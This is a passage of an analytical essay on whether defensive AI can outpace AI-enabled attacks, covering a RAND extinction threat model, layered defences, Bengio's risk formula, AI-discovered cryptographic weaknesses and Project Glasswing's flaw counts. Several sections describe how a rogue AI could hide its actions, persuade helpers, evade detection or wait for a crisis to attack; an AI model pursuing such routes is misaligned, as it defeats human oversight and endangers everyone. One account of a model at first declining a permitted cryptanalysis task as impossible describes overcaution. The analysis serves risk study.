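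Michael Vermeer of RAND reports a more detailed test in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team asked whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that it would need four things together:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
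- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people once society collapsed

The attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. The team thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves.

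This is good evidence that one domain is not enough for extinction, but much weaker evidence about other catastrophes, which the team deliberately left out. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. But it would also kill about eight billion, and most people would consider that a failure of defence. A lasting takeover probably requires more than mass killing does, because the AI would need power stations and data centres to keep working afterwards. The theorem's premise is therefore most plausible for sudden mass death, and less plausible for extinction or permanent rule by an AI.

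### Why an attack may have to pass several layers

The best reply to the theorem is that winning in even one domain may be very hard. With defence in depth, an attack has to get past several layers of protection on the same route. If five layers each stop half of all attacks and fail independently, only 0.5⁵ of attacks get through, or about 3%. Multiplying the probabilities now favours the defender, because the attacker has to get past every layer.

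An intruder has to stay hidden throughout an operation, while a defender may need to notice only one sign of it. The security specialist Richard Bejtlich called this the intruder's dilemma in TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), and observed that people are more likely to notice bigger incidents. Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance of being caught on each computer it enters. If it enters 20, its chance of being caught rises to 64%.

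A rogue AI that needed to take over thousands of machines, earn money and recruit helpers would risk detection at every step. However, detection depends on how much defenders can see, and Bejtlich notes that security teams often don't control the computers they are supposed to protect. Detection also has to come early enough. If defenders notice a thief who has copied half of a company's files, they can still save the other half, but noticing a contagious disease after its release may not stop it.

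Layers of defence on one route don't protect the others. If each layer stops half the attacks that reach it, and nine routes have five layers each while the tenth has only one, half of all attacks on the tenth will succeed. A sixth layer on each of the strong routes would cut the share of attacks that get through there from 3% to 1.6%, but it would not affect an attacker who used the tenth. A second layer on the tenth would cut that attacker's success rate from 50% to 25%.

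### When layers fail together

The 3% figure depends on the layers failing independently. If all five fail against exactly the same attacks, 50% of attacks get through, and four of the layers add nothing. Even if the layers give the same result for only a fifth of attacks and independent results for the rest, about 12.5% get through, four times as many as with full independence.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about methods for keeping AI aligned. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together only once in ten billion times when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time when their failures coincide perfectly.

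Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment methods against seven general ways they might fail. Three cheap methods shared almost all their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and all depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce. Under six of the seven methods, a model might generalise dangerously from its alignment training. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments.

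One of their conclusions is useful for any layered defence: a less reliable layer may add more protection than a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances from the existing layers. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of attacks. A second layer that misses the same 10% adds nothing, but one that misses 30%, independently of the first, cuts the share that gets past both to 3%.

Layers of defence can fail together when they depend on the same thing. Five monitoring programs that run on one server all stop when somebody switches it off, and an attacker who steals one administrator password may be able to disable them all.

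Attackers also make the layers' failures correlated by choosing their methods. An attacker who can buy the defender's security products can test methods against them privately and discard any that a layer stops. If each method has a 3% chance of passing all five layers, an attacker who tests 100 independent methods has about a 95% chance of finding one that works. Layers that seem independent in tests on ordinary attacks may therefore still fail together against the attack this person chooses.

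Using the same AI model in several layers of a defence can make those layers fail together. Suppose a company uses one model to write its software, check the code for flaws and watch the network for intruders. If the model doesn't recognise a certain kind of flaw, it may write code with that flaw, approve it and then miss the intruder who exploits it.

Buying models from different companies may help less than defenders hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers later became known. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper suggests this is because the models learned from much of the same internet text, were trained on human feedback in similar ways, and share the same basic design.

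Some of this correlation has nothing to do with AI, though, since a surprising election result will make nearly every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. The forecasting result is a good reason to test whether different models miss the same attacks, but forecasting differs from security, so a hospital can't use the result to estimate how often they will.

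Many organisations may end up with the same model even if each chooses sensibly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring system can look best to each organisation and still leave society worse off, because everyone then makes the same mistakes. If 100 hospitals all buy the same intrusion detector because it is the best available, an attacker who finds one way past it can enter all 100.

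Whether correlation helps or hurts depends on where it occurs. The table uses the same invented numbers as before.

| | Independent failures | Failures that always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers on one route, each stopping half of attacks: share that gets through | 3% | 50% |
| Ten routes, each failing 1% of the time: chance that at least one fails in a year | 9.6% | 1% |

Correlation between layers helps the attacker. Correlation between routes makes failures rarer, but when they do happen, every route fails at once. If society could not recover from even one failed route, it is better for failures to coincide, because there will be fewer years in which any route fails. If society could survive one failed route but not ten, it is better for failures to be independent. A hospital should therefore avoid relying on one model for all the layers that protect its records. Whether every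 hospital in a country should use the same model is harder to decide, because it depends on whether the country could cope with losing all its hospitals at once.

### What this does to Bengio's estimate of risk

Bengio's formula from earlier puts the risk of catastrophe at

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

PA is the chance that superhuman AI becomes affordable. If it does, PB is the chance that someone gives it a catastrophic goal, and PC is the chance that someone makes it dangerously misaligned. PD is the chance that existing defences still prevent a catastrophe.

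Suppose, as an illustration, that PA is 0.5, PB is 0.9 and PC is 0.5. The chance that the defences will face such an AI is 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%. The risk of catastrophe is then about 5% if PD is 0.9, and about 24% if PD is 0.5.

A small change on each route can cause that difference. Ten independent routes that each hold 99% of the time give a PD of about 0.9. If each holds only 93% of the time, PD falls to about 0.5. Someone studying only one route might think the decline hardly mattered, but the risk of catastrophe would be about five times as high.

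The same arithmetic applies to the number of people who could start an attack. Bengio remarks that restricting access to such AI by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. With the numbers above, the reduction would be closer to 300-fold, if PB and PC are high because very many people each have a small, independent chance of starting an attack. That is still a large reduction, and it is one reason Bengio would not trust defensive AI alone to be a "silver bullet".

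Since nobody knows the four probabilities, Bengio recommends calculating the risk for many plausible sets of values and averaging the results. This can give a very different answer from averaging each probability first. Suppose someone thinks AI progress is equally likely to be fast, with PA at 0.9 and PD at 0.5, or slow, with PA at 0.1 and PD at 0.9. If PB and PC stay the same, the average risk is about 22%. Putting the average PA of 0.5 and the average PD of 0.7 into the formula gives only 14%, because it does not account for the defences being weakest in the scenario where they are most likely to face a dangerous AI.

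PD also depends on the attacker's choices. Brown and Cox criticise a similar formula for terrorism, which multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and the harm it would do. They point out that the chance of success depends on the attacker's patience, because a patient attacker waits for a good moment. If a country's defences would hold 90% of the time in an ordinary month but only 50% of the time while it was coping with a war or a pandemic, a rogue AI that could wait for such a crisis would face a PD of 0.5.

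## Defending against attacks nobody has foreseen

The calculations so far cover only the attack routes that defenders have thought to list. Defenders' options against a route missing from the list depend on exactly what they don't know.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Defenders may not know about a new instance of a familiar problem. A hospital's IT staff don't know which flaws remain in their records software, but they know it has some and roughly what they look like. They can use AI to search for these flaws, rewrite old code in a safer language, and install fixes quickly. They can also estimate from past experience how many flaws to expect.

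A trusted defence may also depend on a false assumption. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the reaction. It added so much that the explosion reached 15 million tons, and fallout landed on inhabited islands. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have caught the mistake. Defenders can guard against such errors by writing down what each defence assumes, paying people to attack those assumptions, and keeping a replacement that depends on different ones.

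Attackers may use a method that no defender has imagined. Until the 1990s, most designers of secret codes worried about whether someone could solve the underlying mathematics. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out some secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them. Nobody can test a defence against a method they haven't thought of, so defenders have to rely on protections that limit the harm whatever method the attacker uses.

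A new method of attack becomes a familiar problem once someone has published it. Designers now routinely check for timing attacks, for example. But this knowledge comes too late if the first attack causes an irrecoverable failure.

### Why people expected cryptography to favour defenders

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information secret and to prove who sent it. When a customer visits a bank's website, the browser uses a digital signature to check that the site is genuine, then encrypts the traffic so nobody else can read it. Cryptography also protects private calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and electrical grids, as Paoletto (2026) explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

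Cryptography has long looked like an ideal field for defenders because the attacker's work grows much faster than the defender's. If a secret key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, someone who could try a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Each extra digit doubles that time and adds almost no work for the defender. If the attacker buys a thousand times as many computers, the defender can cancel the advantage by adding ten digits.

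Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, depends on mathematical problems that seem very hard to solve. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that for many of these systems, people can prove that any efficient attack would also give an efficient solution to a particular problem. Nobody knows for certain how hard that problem is, so the security of the system depends on an assumption.

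Cryptographers test such assumptions by inviting everyone to attack them. NIST, the American standards institute, has spent nearly a decade choosing "post-quantum" systems, which are meant to resist the quantum computers that could one day break most of today's public-key cryptography. Someone broke one candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. The process catches some bad designs, but until recently nobody could tell how many weaknesses were too subtle for human reviewers to find.

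### What AI found in 2026

AI companies reported four relevant results in 2026. Nobody has publicly linked any of them to a real theft of data.

| Target | In use? | What AI weakened | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, a proposed signature system | No | Effective key length, cut by half | Larger keys are still impractical to attack |
| AES with seven of its ten rounds | No, only in research | The best attack became 200 to 800 times faster | The full AES cipher |
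| Structured lattices | Yes, in two NIST standards | Security against quantum computers at enormous sizes | Both standards at the sizes people use |
| Algorithms that nobody has named | Yes | Not public | NIST's post-quantum standards |

HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped to organise the project.

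HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain symmetry in HAWK's lattice could use it in an attack, but they didn't know whether it could be found efficiently. One copy of Claude Mythos dismissed the idea as unworkable before another saw how to use it. For HAWK's smallest keys, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack in July. The designers then withdrew HAWK, as Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*.

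The AES result was a smaller advance against a much more heavily studied system. At first the model would not look for an improvement, treating one as impossible, and a researcher had to prompt it repeatedly. It then found the new attack in about a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to confirm that it was correct. More than one model can break ciphers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models were tested on 191 code-breaking tasks and that each broke between six and 12 full-strength systems.

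In the lattice results of 30 November, Anthropic's model found a new way for a quantum computer to solve some of the problems that two cryptographic standards rely on, but no better way for an ordinary computer to do so. One of these standards, ML-KEM, already protects connections in the Chrome and Safari browsers (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

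Anthropic had shown the work to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. Their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), found that the new attack would need vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) notes that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few.

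An attack can be a mathematical advance and still be useless in practice. Suppose that breaking a system of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps with the old attack and *n*¹⁰⁰ steps with a new one. At size 100, the old attack takes about 10³⁰ steps and the new one takes 10²⁰⁰. The new attack takes fewer steps only once the size reaches about 1,000. Anthropic's attack similarly gains its advantage at sizes far larger than those in the standards. CIRG expects people to improve it soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break.

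The fourth result is potentially the most serious. On 2 December the US government announced that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company had independently discovered such weaknesses, in algorithms that help to secure the internet, during tests of models it had not released. Because the problem is mathematical, it has been there from the start. The companies say the public faces no immediate threat and the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods.

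Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms have the weaknesses. The NSA, the American agency that breaks codes and protects government networks, published a list of algorithms to replace. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from this list that 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the internet relies on, are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Hurst was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already left these curves out.

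Schneier says he heard from a reliable source that the elliptic curve P-256 is broken. Cryptographers call a system broken if an attack takes less computation than the designers claimed, even when it still takes far too much to carry out. So the claim could be true without anyone being able to read a bank customer's messages.

### What the findings mean for defenders

The HAWK result is good evidence that experts can trust a false assumption for years. HAWK was only a candidate, but the unnamed algorithms passed every public test and went into use. A shared assumption can also connect attack routes that look separate. A hospital's patient records, salary payments and software updates may all depend on the same algorithm, so one discovery could put them all at risk.

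But the findings are also encouraging, because defenders appear to have made them first. They told the people who needed to know, withheld the most dangerous details, and already had new standards to move to. Those standards existed because people had spent years preparing for quantum computers, which turned out to help against a different threat too. Whitehouse says post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

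Defenders may not have been the first to find these weaknesses, since a spy agency that had already found them would probably have kept quiet. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read them later. Switching to a new encryption system will not protect the messages they have already copied.

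The switch will also take years. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030, and American government agencies have until 2035 to finish (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). If attackers get an AI in 2028 that can find the same weaknesses, slow organisations could be exposed for several years. But Soghoian fears that hurried upgrades will take important systems down. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new and experts have had less time to attack them. NIST (2026) says it remains confident in them.

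Governments could also lose the advantage early discovery gave them. The NSA is considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026). Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the agency has already shut such research down. The NSA denies that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Restrictions might stop a dangerous discovery from leaking, but they would restrain only the companies that obey them, and foreign attackers could keep searching.

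Cryptography was an unusually favourable case. Defenders could study the same mathematics as attackers, and they had a replacement ready. Many devices will receive it through automatic updates, which are not possible for the human immune system.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if an invention had no good defence. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls do both good and harm, and a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball so far because of luck rather than careful policy.

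Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons, which need materials so hard to produce that few groups other than states could make them. He asks us to imagine that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known that nuclear weapons would be harder to make than that.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, the police can't reliably prevent individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, countries can't reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate, and human motives vary so much that a few people want destruction. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the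 death of 15% of the world's population. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

- **Easy nukes (type 1):** individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, as in the example with the sheets of glass.
- **Safe first strike (type 2a):** powerful states can cause devastation and have a strong incentive to do it, for instance because whoever attacks first wins.
- **Worse global warming (type 2b):** very many people have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the total harm is devastating.
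- **Surprising strangelets (type 0):** a technology has a hidden danger, and its inventors cause a catastrophe by accident.

Defensive AI might help most with the first kind, by detecting attacks or limiting their effects. It could worsen the second if it protected one state so well that the state no longer feared retaliation.

Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true. He doubts that humanity could stop technological progress altogether, and discusses much stronger policing and global governance as ways to make the world safe. In one thought experiment, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can intervene before anyone uses a civilization-destroying technology.

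In the magazine *Aeon* in 2021, the philosopher Émile Torres criticised this idea as an example of the extreme measures that people can justify by appealing to concern about humanity's distant future. A government that could watch everyone could also crush all opposition, perhaps permanently. Bostrom acknowledges this danger, so the disagreement is largely about which risk is greater.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise a broader assumption in this field, that dangerous technologies will arrive whatever people decide. Their criticism seems strong here, because a government able to watch everyone on earth could presumably also stop a few laboratories.

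David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) adds a danger that Bostrom's urn metaphor does not cover. Civilisation might become so complex and interdependent that an ordinary shock could make it collapse, even if nobody drew a black ball. Watching inventors would not help against that danger.

Bostrom's urn metaphor is also misleading because a ball's colour never changes, whereas the danger of an invention depends on what else people have invented. A new airborne disease might devastate a city with poorly ventilated buildings but do much less harm in one with good air filters. Bostrom accepts that other inventions can reduce the danger, and recommends developing protective technologies before dangerous ones where possible.

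### Whether ignorance favours attackers

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, cites uncertainty about future inventions as a reason not to build it. Its *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* imagines an AI far smarter than humans that invents self-replicating nanobots or tiny machines that influence people's brains. PauseAI concludes that we are at a disadvantage because we can't predict what such an AI would invent or how to defend against it.

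Not knowing what will be invented is not, by itself, a reason to expect more new weapons than new defences. Unknown inventions could include a treatment for every virus as well as a new kind of virus. And if attackers also don't know about a new weapon, they can't use it.

The argument becomes much stronger if the attacker knows more than the defenders. A rogue AI that had secretly developed a new technology could choose when to use it, and defenders would start preparing only after the attack. This is most plausible if the rogue AI is the most capable AI, and less plausible if defenders have equally capable AI doing the same research, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in cryptography.

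The argument is also stronger if one bad invention can outweigh many good ones. A defence of many routes will probably fail somewhere eventually, and defenders who cope with nearly every new invention may likewise fail to cope with one. If that failure is irrecoverable, their other successes won't make up for it. But early inventions that protect against later ones would lower the risk.

PauseAI separately argues that a virus can spread faster than a vaccine, because the virus copies itself while people have to manufacture and distribute the vaccine. This is a good reason to worry about biology, but it depends on what we know about viruses. The argument about unknown technology needs similar reasons to think that attackers would get it first or that defences would spread too slowly.

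### Protections that work without knowing the attack

Some protections help with all three kinds of ignorance because they don't require defenders to predict the attack. Each still depends on an assumption that could be false.

Isolation, such as keeping a hospital's infusion pumps off its network, limits how far harm can spread even if the intruder uses a method nobody has seen before. But this works only if the hospital knows about every connection. A technician who updates the pumps from a USB stick creates a new connection, which is probably how Stuxnet entered Iran's enrichment plant.

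Redundancy means having more than one of something important, such as a second generator or a copy of patient records. It works only if the same event doesn't destroy them all. In 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant at once. Backups are similarly useless if the attacker can delete them along with the originals.

Using diverse designs reduces that danger. CIRG recommends combining cryptographic systems that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break them all. Like any layers of defence, the systems might still fail together, for instance if they run on the same faulty chip or take their secret keys from the same weak source of random numbers. Combining systems also gives engineers more code to check.

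A diverse set of designs is more useful if people can switch between them. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends making this ability part of the move to post-quantum systems. An organisation that could replace an algorithm in a week would have much less to fear from the next discovery of a weakness. It would still need a sound replacement and would have to learn about the weakness before attackers had done serious damage.

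Spare capacity helps people cope with trouble of almost any origin. A hospital with extra beds, staff and fuel can keep treating patients through a cyberattack, a flood or something nobody predicted. This assumes the reserve is large enough for the emergency. Three days of fuel won't last through a ten-day blackout. Spare capacity also costs money every year and looks wasteful until someone needs it, so managers are often tempted to cut it.

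Anomaly detection, which banks already use to flag suspicious payments, can catch some attacks that no one has described. It can fail if the attack looks normal, if an attacker was already active while the system was learning what is normal, or if no one can respond in time. It could also fail completely against an attacker who can break encryption. A spy could copy a hospital's encrypted messages as they cross the internet and decrypt them elsewhere without changing anything on the hospital's network, so the hospital's detector would have nothing to flag.

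## Software: finding and repairing flaws before they are used

Attackers and defenders have used advanced AI more in software than in any other field, so software offers the best evidence so far on whether defensive AI can keep up. In 2026, AI made flaws much easier to find, but finding them makes people safer only if somebody repairs them and users install the repairs. Both steps still depend heavily on human work.

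### The life of a flaw

Someone discovers a flaw, confirms that it is real, and reports it to the maintainers, the people responsible for the software's code. The maintainers write a repair, and users install it.

Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that an attacker could have used the flaw to run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The maintainers have repaired the flaw, but most people don't know that their devices contain wolfSSL, so they depend on the device makers to adopt the new version and send it out.

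By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes it 90 days later, or about 45 days after a repair comes out if that is sooner. This gives everyone time to act, provided attackers don't find the flaw in the meantime. If an attacker had a 1% chance of finding it independently each day, the chance would be about 13% over two weeks and 60% over 90 days.

Some researchers now publish the flaws an AI finds at once, as Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, because other AIs could find the same flaws. Users can then protect themselves immediately, perhaps by switching off the affected feature, but attackers also learn of the flaw before a repair exists.

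| Stage | How AI helps defenders | How AI helps attackers | What is still slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | It searches more code than people could read | It does the same for them | Very little |
| Confirmation | It can show that a flaw is real | They need to confirm only the flaws they plan to use | Experts weeding out false or exaggerated findings |
| Disclosure | It drafts reports | It studies published reports | Maintainers reading the reports |
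| Repair | It proposes repairs | It works out the flaw from a published repair | Making sure the repair breaks nothing else |
| Installation | It could test repairs on a copy of the system | It helps them attack before users update | Approval, downtime and devices that nobody can update |

### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. The project gave selected defenders access to the Mythos Preview model, which the company kept from the public. It began with about 50 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

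By 22 May, Anthropic and the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and repaired 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. These are the companies' own counts, and Epoch AI noted that part of the increase came from searching harder.

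Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulations of multi-step attacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. This is evidence of what attackers could do with such a model, but not of how it would fare against a real company whose staff were watching. AISI has also worked with the NCSC on defence. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* names three uses for AI there: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response.

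Outsiders can't see most of what the partners found in their own products, but more is public about Anthropic's separate search of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had searched more than 1,000 projects and listed 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical in severity.

Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were both real and as serious as the model had estimated. If the same share held for the rest, the search would have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in a few months.

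### How many flaws have been repaired

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the vulnerabilities it has found in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) posted the figures for 22 May to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic updated the figures on 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
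| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a repair | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a repair | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws without a repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been repaired doubled, but the number still unrepaired tripled. Many of the flaws in the November total had been reported recently, so maintainers had had little time to repair them, but this explains only part of the backlog. By 2 November, maintainers had known about the first 1,596 flaws for more than five months. Even if all 629 repairs were for those flaws, only 39% of them would have been repaired.

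Anthropic may not know of every repair, and some reports don't require one. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that they had reviewed only about 17% of all findings. The 94.2% also includes flaws that others had already reported and real flaws that maintainers see no need to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

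The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, found many of the reports unhelpful. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), they had published 34 reports from Anthropic, of which they had confirmed six as low-severity flaws, decided that 19 did not describe security flaws, and not yet assessed nine.

VulnCheck is too harsh in calling the project's record a "staggering failure" because Anthropic's ledger marks only 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed. KIberblick notes that Anthropic's count of 629 repairs also includes those made by maintainers who never answered the report. Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about nearly 33,000 of the findings, so it makes little sense to count those as failures to repair. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so both have an interest in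 how people read the figures.

There are too few people to review and repair the flaws. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of them on to maintainers. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to repair, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Many of these maintainers are unpaid. The part of the OpenJS Foundation that catalogues flaws in widely used JavaScript software stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026) explains in *Newsletter #017* that volunteers do most of the checking and repair in this field, and that the foundation wanted to show them that it was acceptable to take a break. No emergency arose during that time. Despite the break, the foundation published 34 flaws in September, its highest monthly total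 so far.

Repairs go faster when an organisation is fixing its own code. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of an Anthropic security product. Paid staff can also help with open-source code. The software company Red Hat has repaired 400 open-source flaws through its Lightwell project, according to *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026).

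Careful checking seems to help too. KIberblick has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects through its own search. It checks each finding before sending it to maintainers with evidence, and it says they have repaired 80% of the flaws. Fifteen projects are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that some of Anthropic's backlog comes from sending reports faster than people can check them.

Delay also gives others time to find the same flaws. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in early September and 1,670 in early November. Some of this increase may reflect a change in record-keeping, but if it is real, separate searches are finding many of the same flaws. Defenders are then likely to find the flaws that attackers find, which helps as long as repairs follow. Until then, an attacker's search would probably find many of the unrepaired flaws too.

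### Whether attacks have increased too

As Martin observed, record numbers of repairs had not brought a comparable rise in attacks by September 2026. Microsoft announced about 100 flaws a month before June. Hinton, citing counts by Cisco's security research group Talos, reports 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had already used only three of the September flaws and one of the October ones.

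These figures show that finding many more flaws does not automatically lead to many more attacks, but they don't show that the repairs prevented attacks. Talos suggests the simpler explanation that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets and can reuse them. For example, a gang that can already enter 5,000 companies through one flaw would gain little from ten more.

Attacks also take time to appear in the records. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a widely used list of flaws that attackers have exploited, and adds a flaw only once it has evidence of an attack. A spy's break-in at a ministry in August may not appear in any statistics until the following year.

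In later data, exploitation did rise, though more slowly than discovery. Talos found that the number of published flaws had grown by 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list had grown by 37%. The share of published flaws that attackers exploit therefore fell by about a third. But an organisation's danger depends on the number of flaws in its systems that attackers can use, which may have risen.

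Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported a larger increase and found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the number of flaws published each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and that attackers exploited 141 different flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. The monthly rate of exploitation therefore rose by about two-thirds. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100%, presumably because that figure compares different periods.

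None of these figures counts victims. A flaw adds one to the total whether attackers use it against one company or 10,000. Many attacks, such as those that rely on a stolen password, don't need a software flaw.

Google's researchers attribute the increase more to attackers quickly using flaws that were already public than to a wave of zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. One example is a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, which an AI agent built by another company, Hacktron AI, found without human help. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of the flaw's publication, and five more groups by the end of the first week. The discovery protected customers who updated at once but endangered those who were slower to update.

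Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws that AI finds. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had exploited about 1% of them, according to VulnCheck's data in July. By November, VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with finding 442 catalogued flaws, two of which attackers had exploited. Defenders may have repaired the others in time, or the others may never have been much use to an attacker, so the low figure doesn't show whether finding the flaws made anyone safer.

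Fixing flaws quickly matters more than it used to for the minority that attackers exploit. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports figures from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. A company that installs updates on the first of each month waits about 15 days on average, and by then most attacks will have begun.

### What happens when people don't install repairs

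In the earlier example of a program with 1,000 flaws, suppose again that attackers find 99% of them and the maker repairs 99% first. The number of flaws that attackers can use against a particular user then depends on how many of the repairs that user installs.

| Share of repairs installed in time | Flaws that attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 10 |
| 99% | 20 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 90% | 108 |
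| 80% | 206 |

Better AI for finding flaws barely helps a user who installs only 80% of the repairs. If the maker bought a much better model and repaired 99.9% of the flaws, attackers could still use 199 of them. Installing 90% of the repairs instead of 80% would reduce the number to 108.

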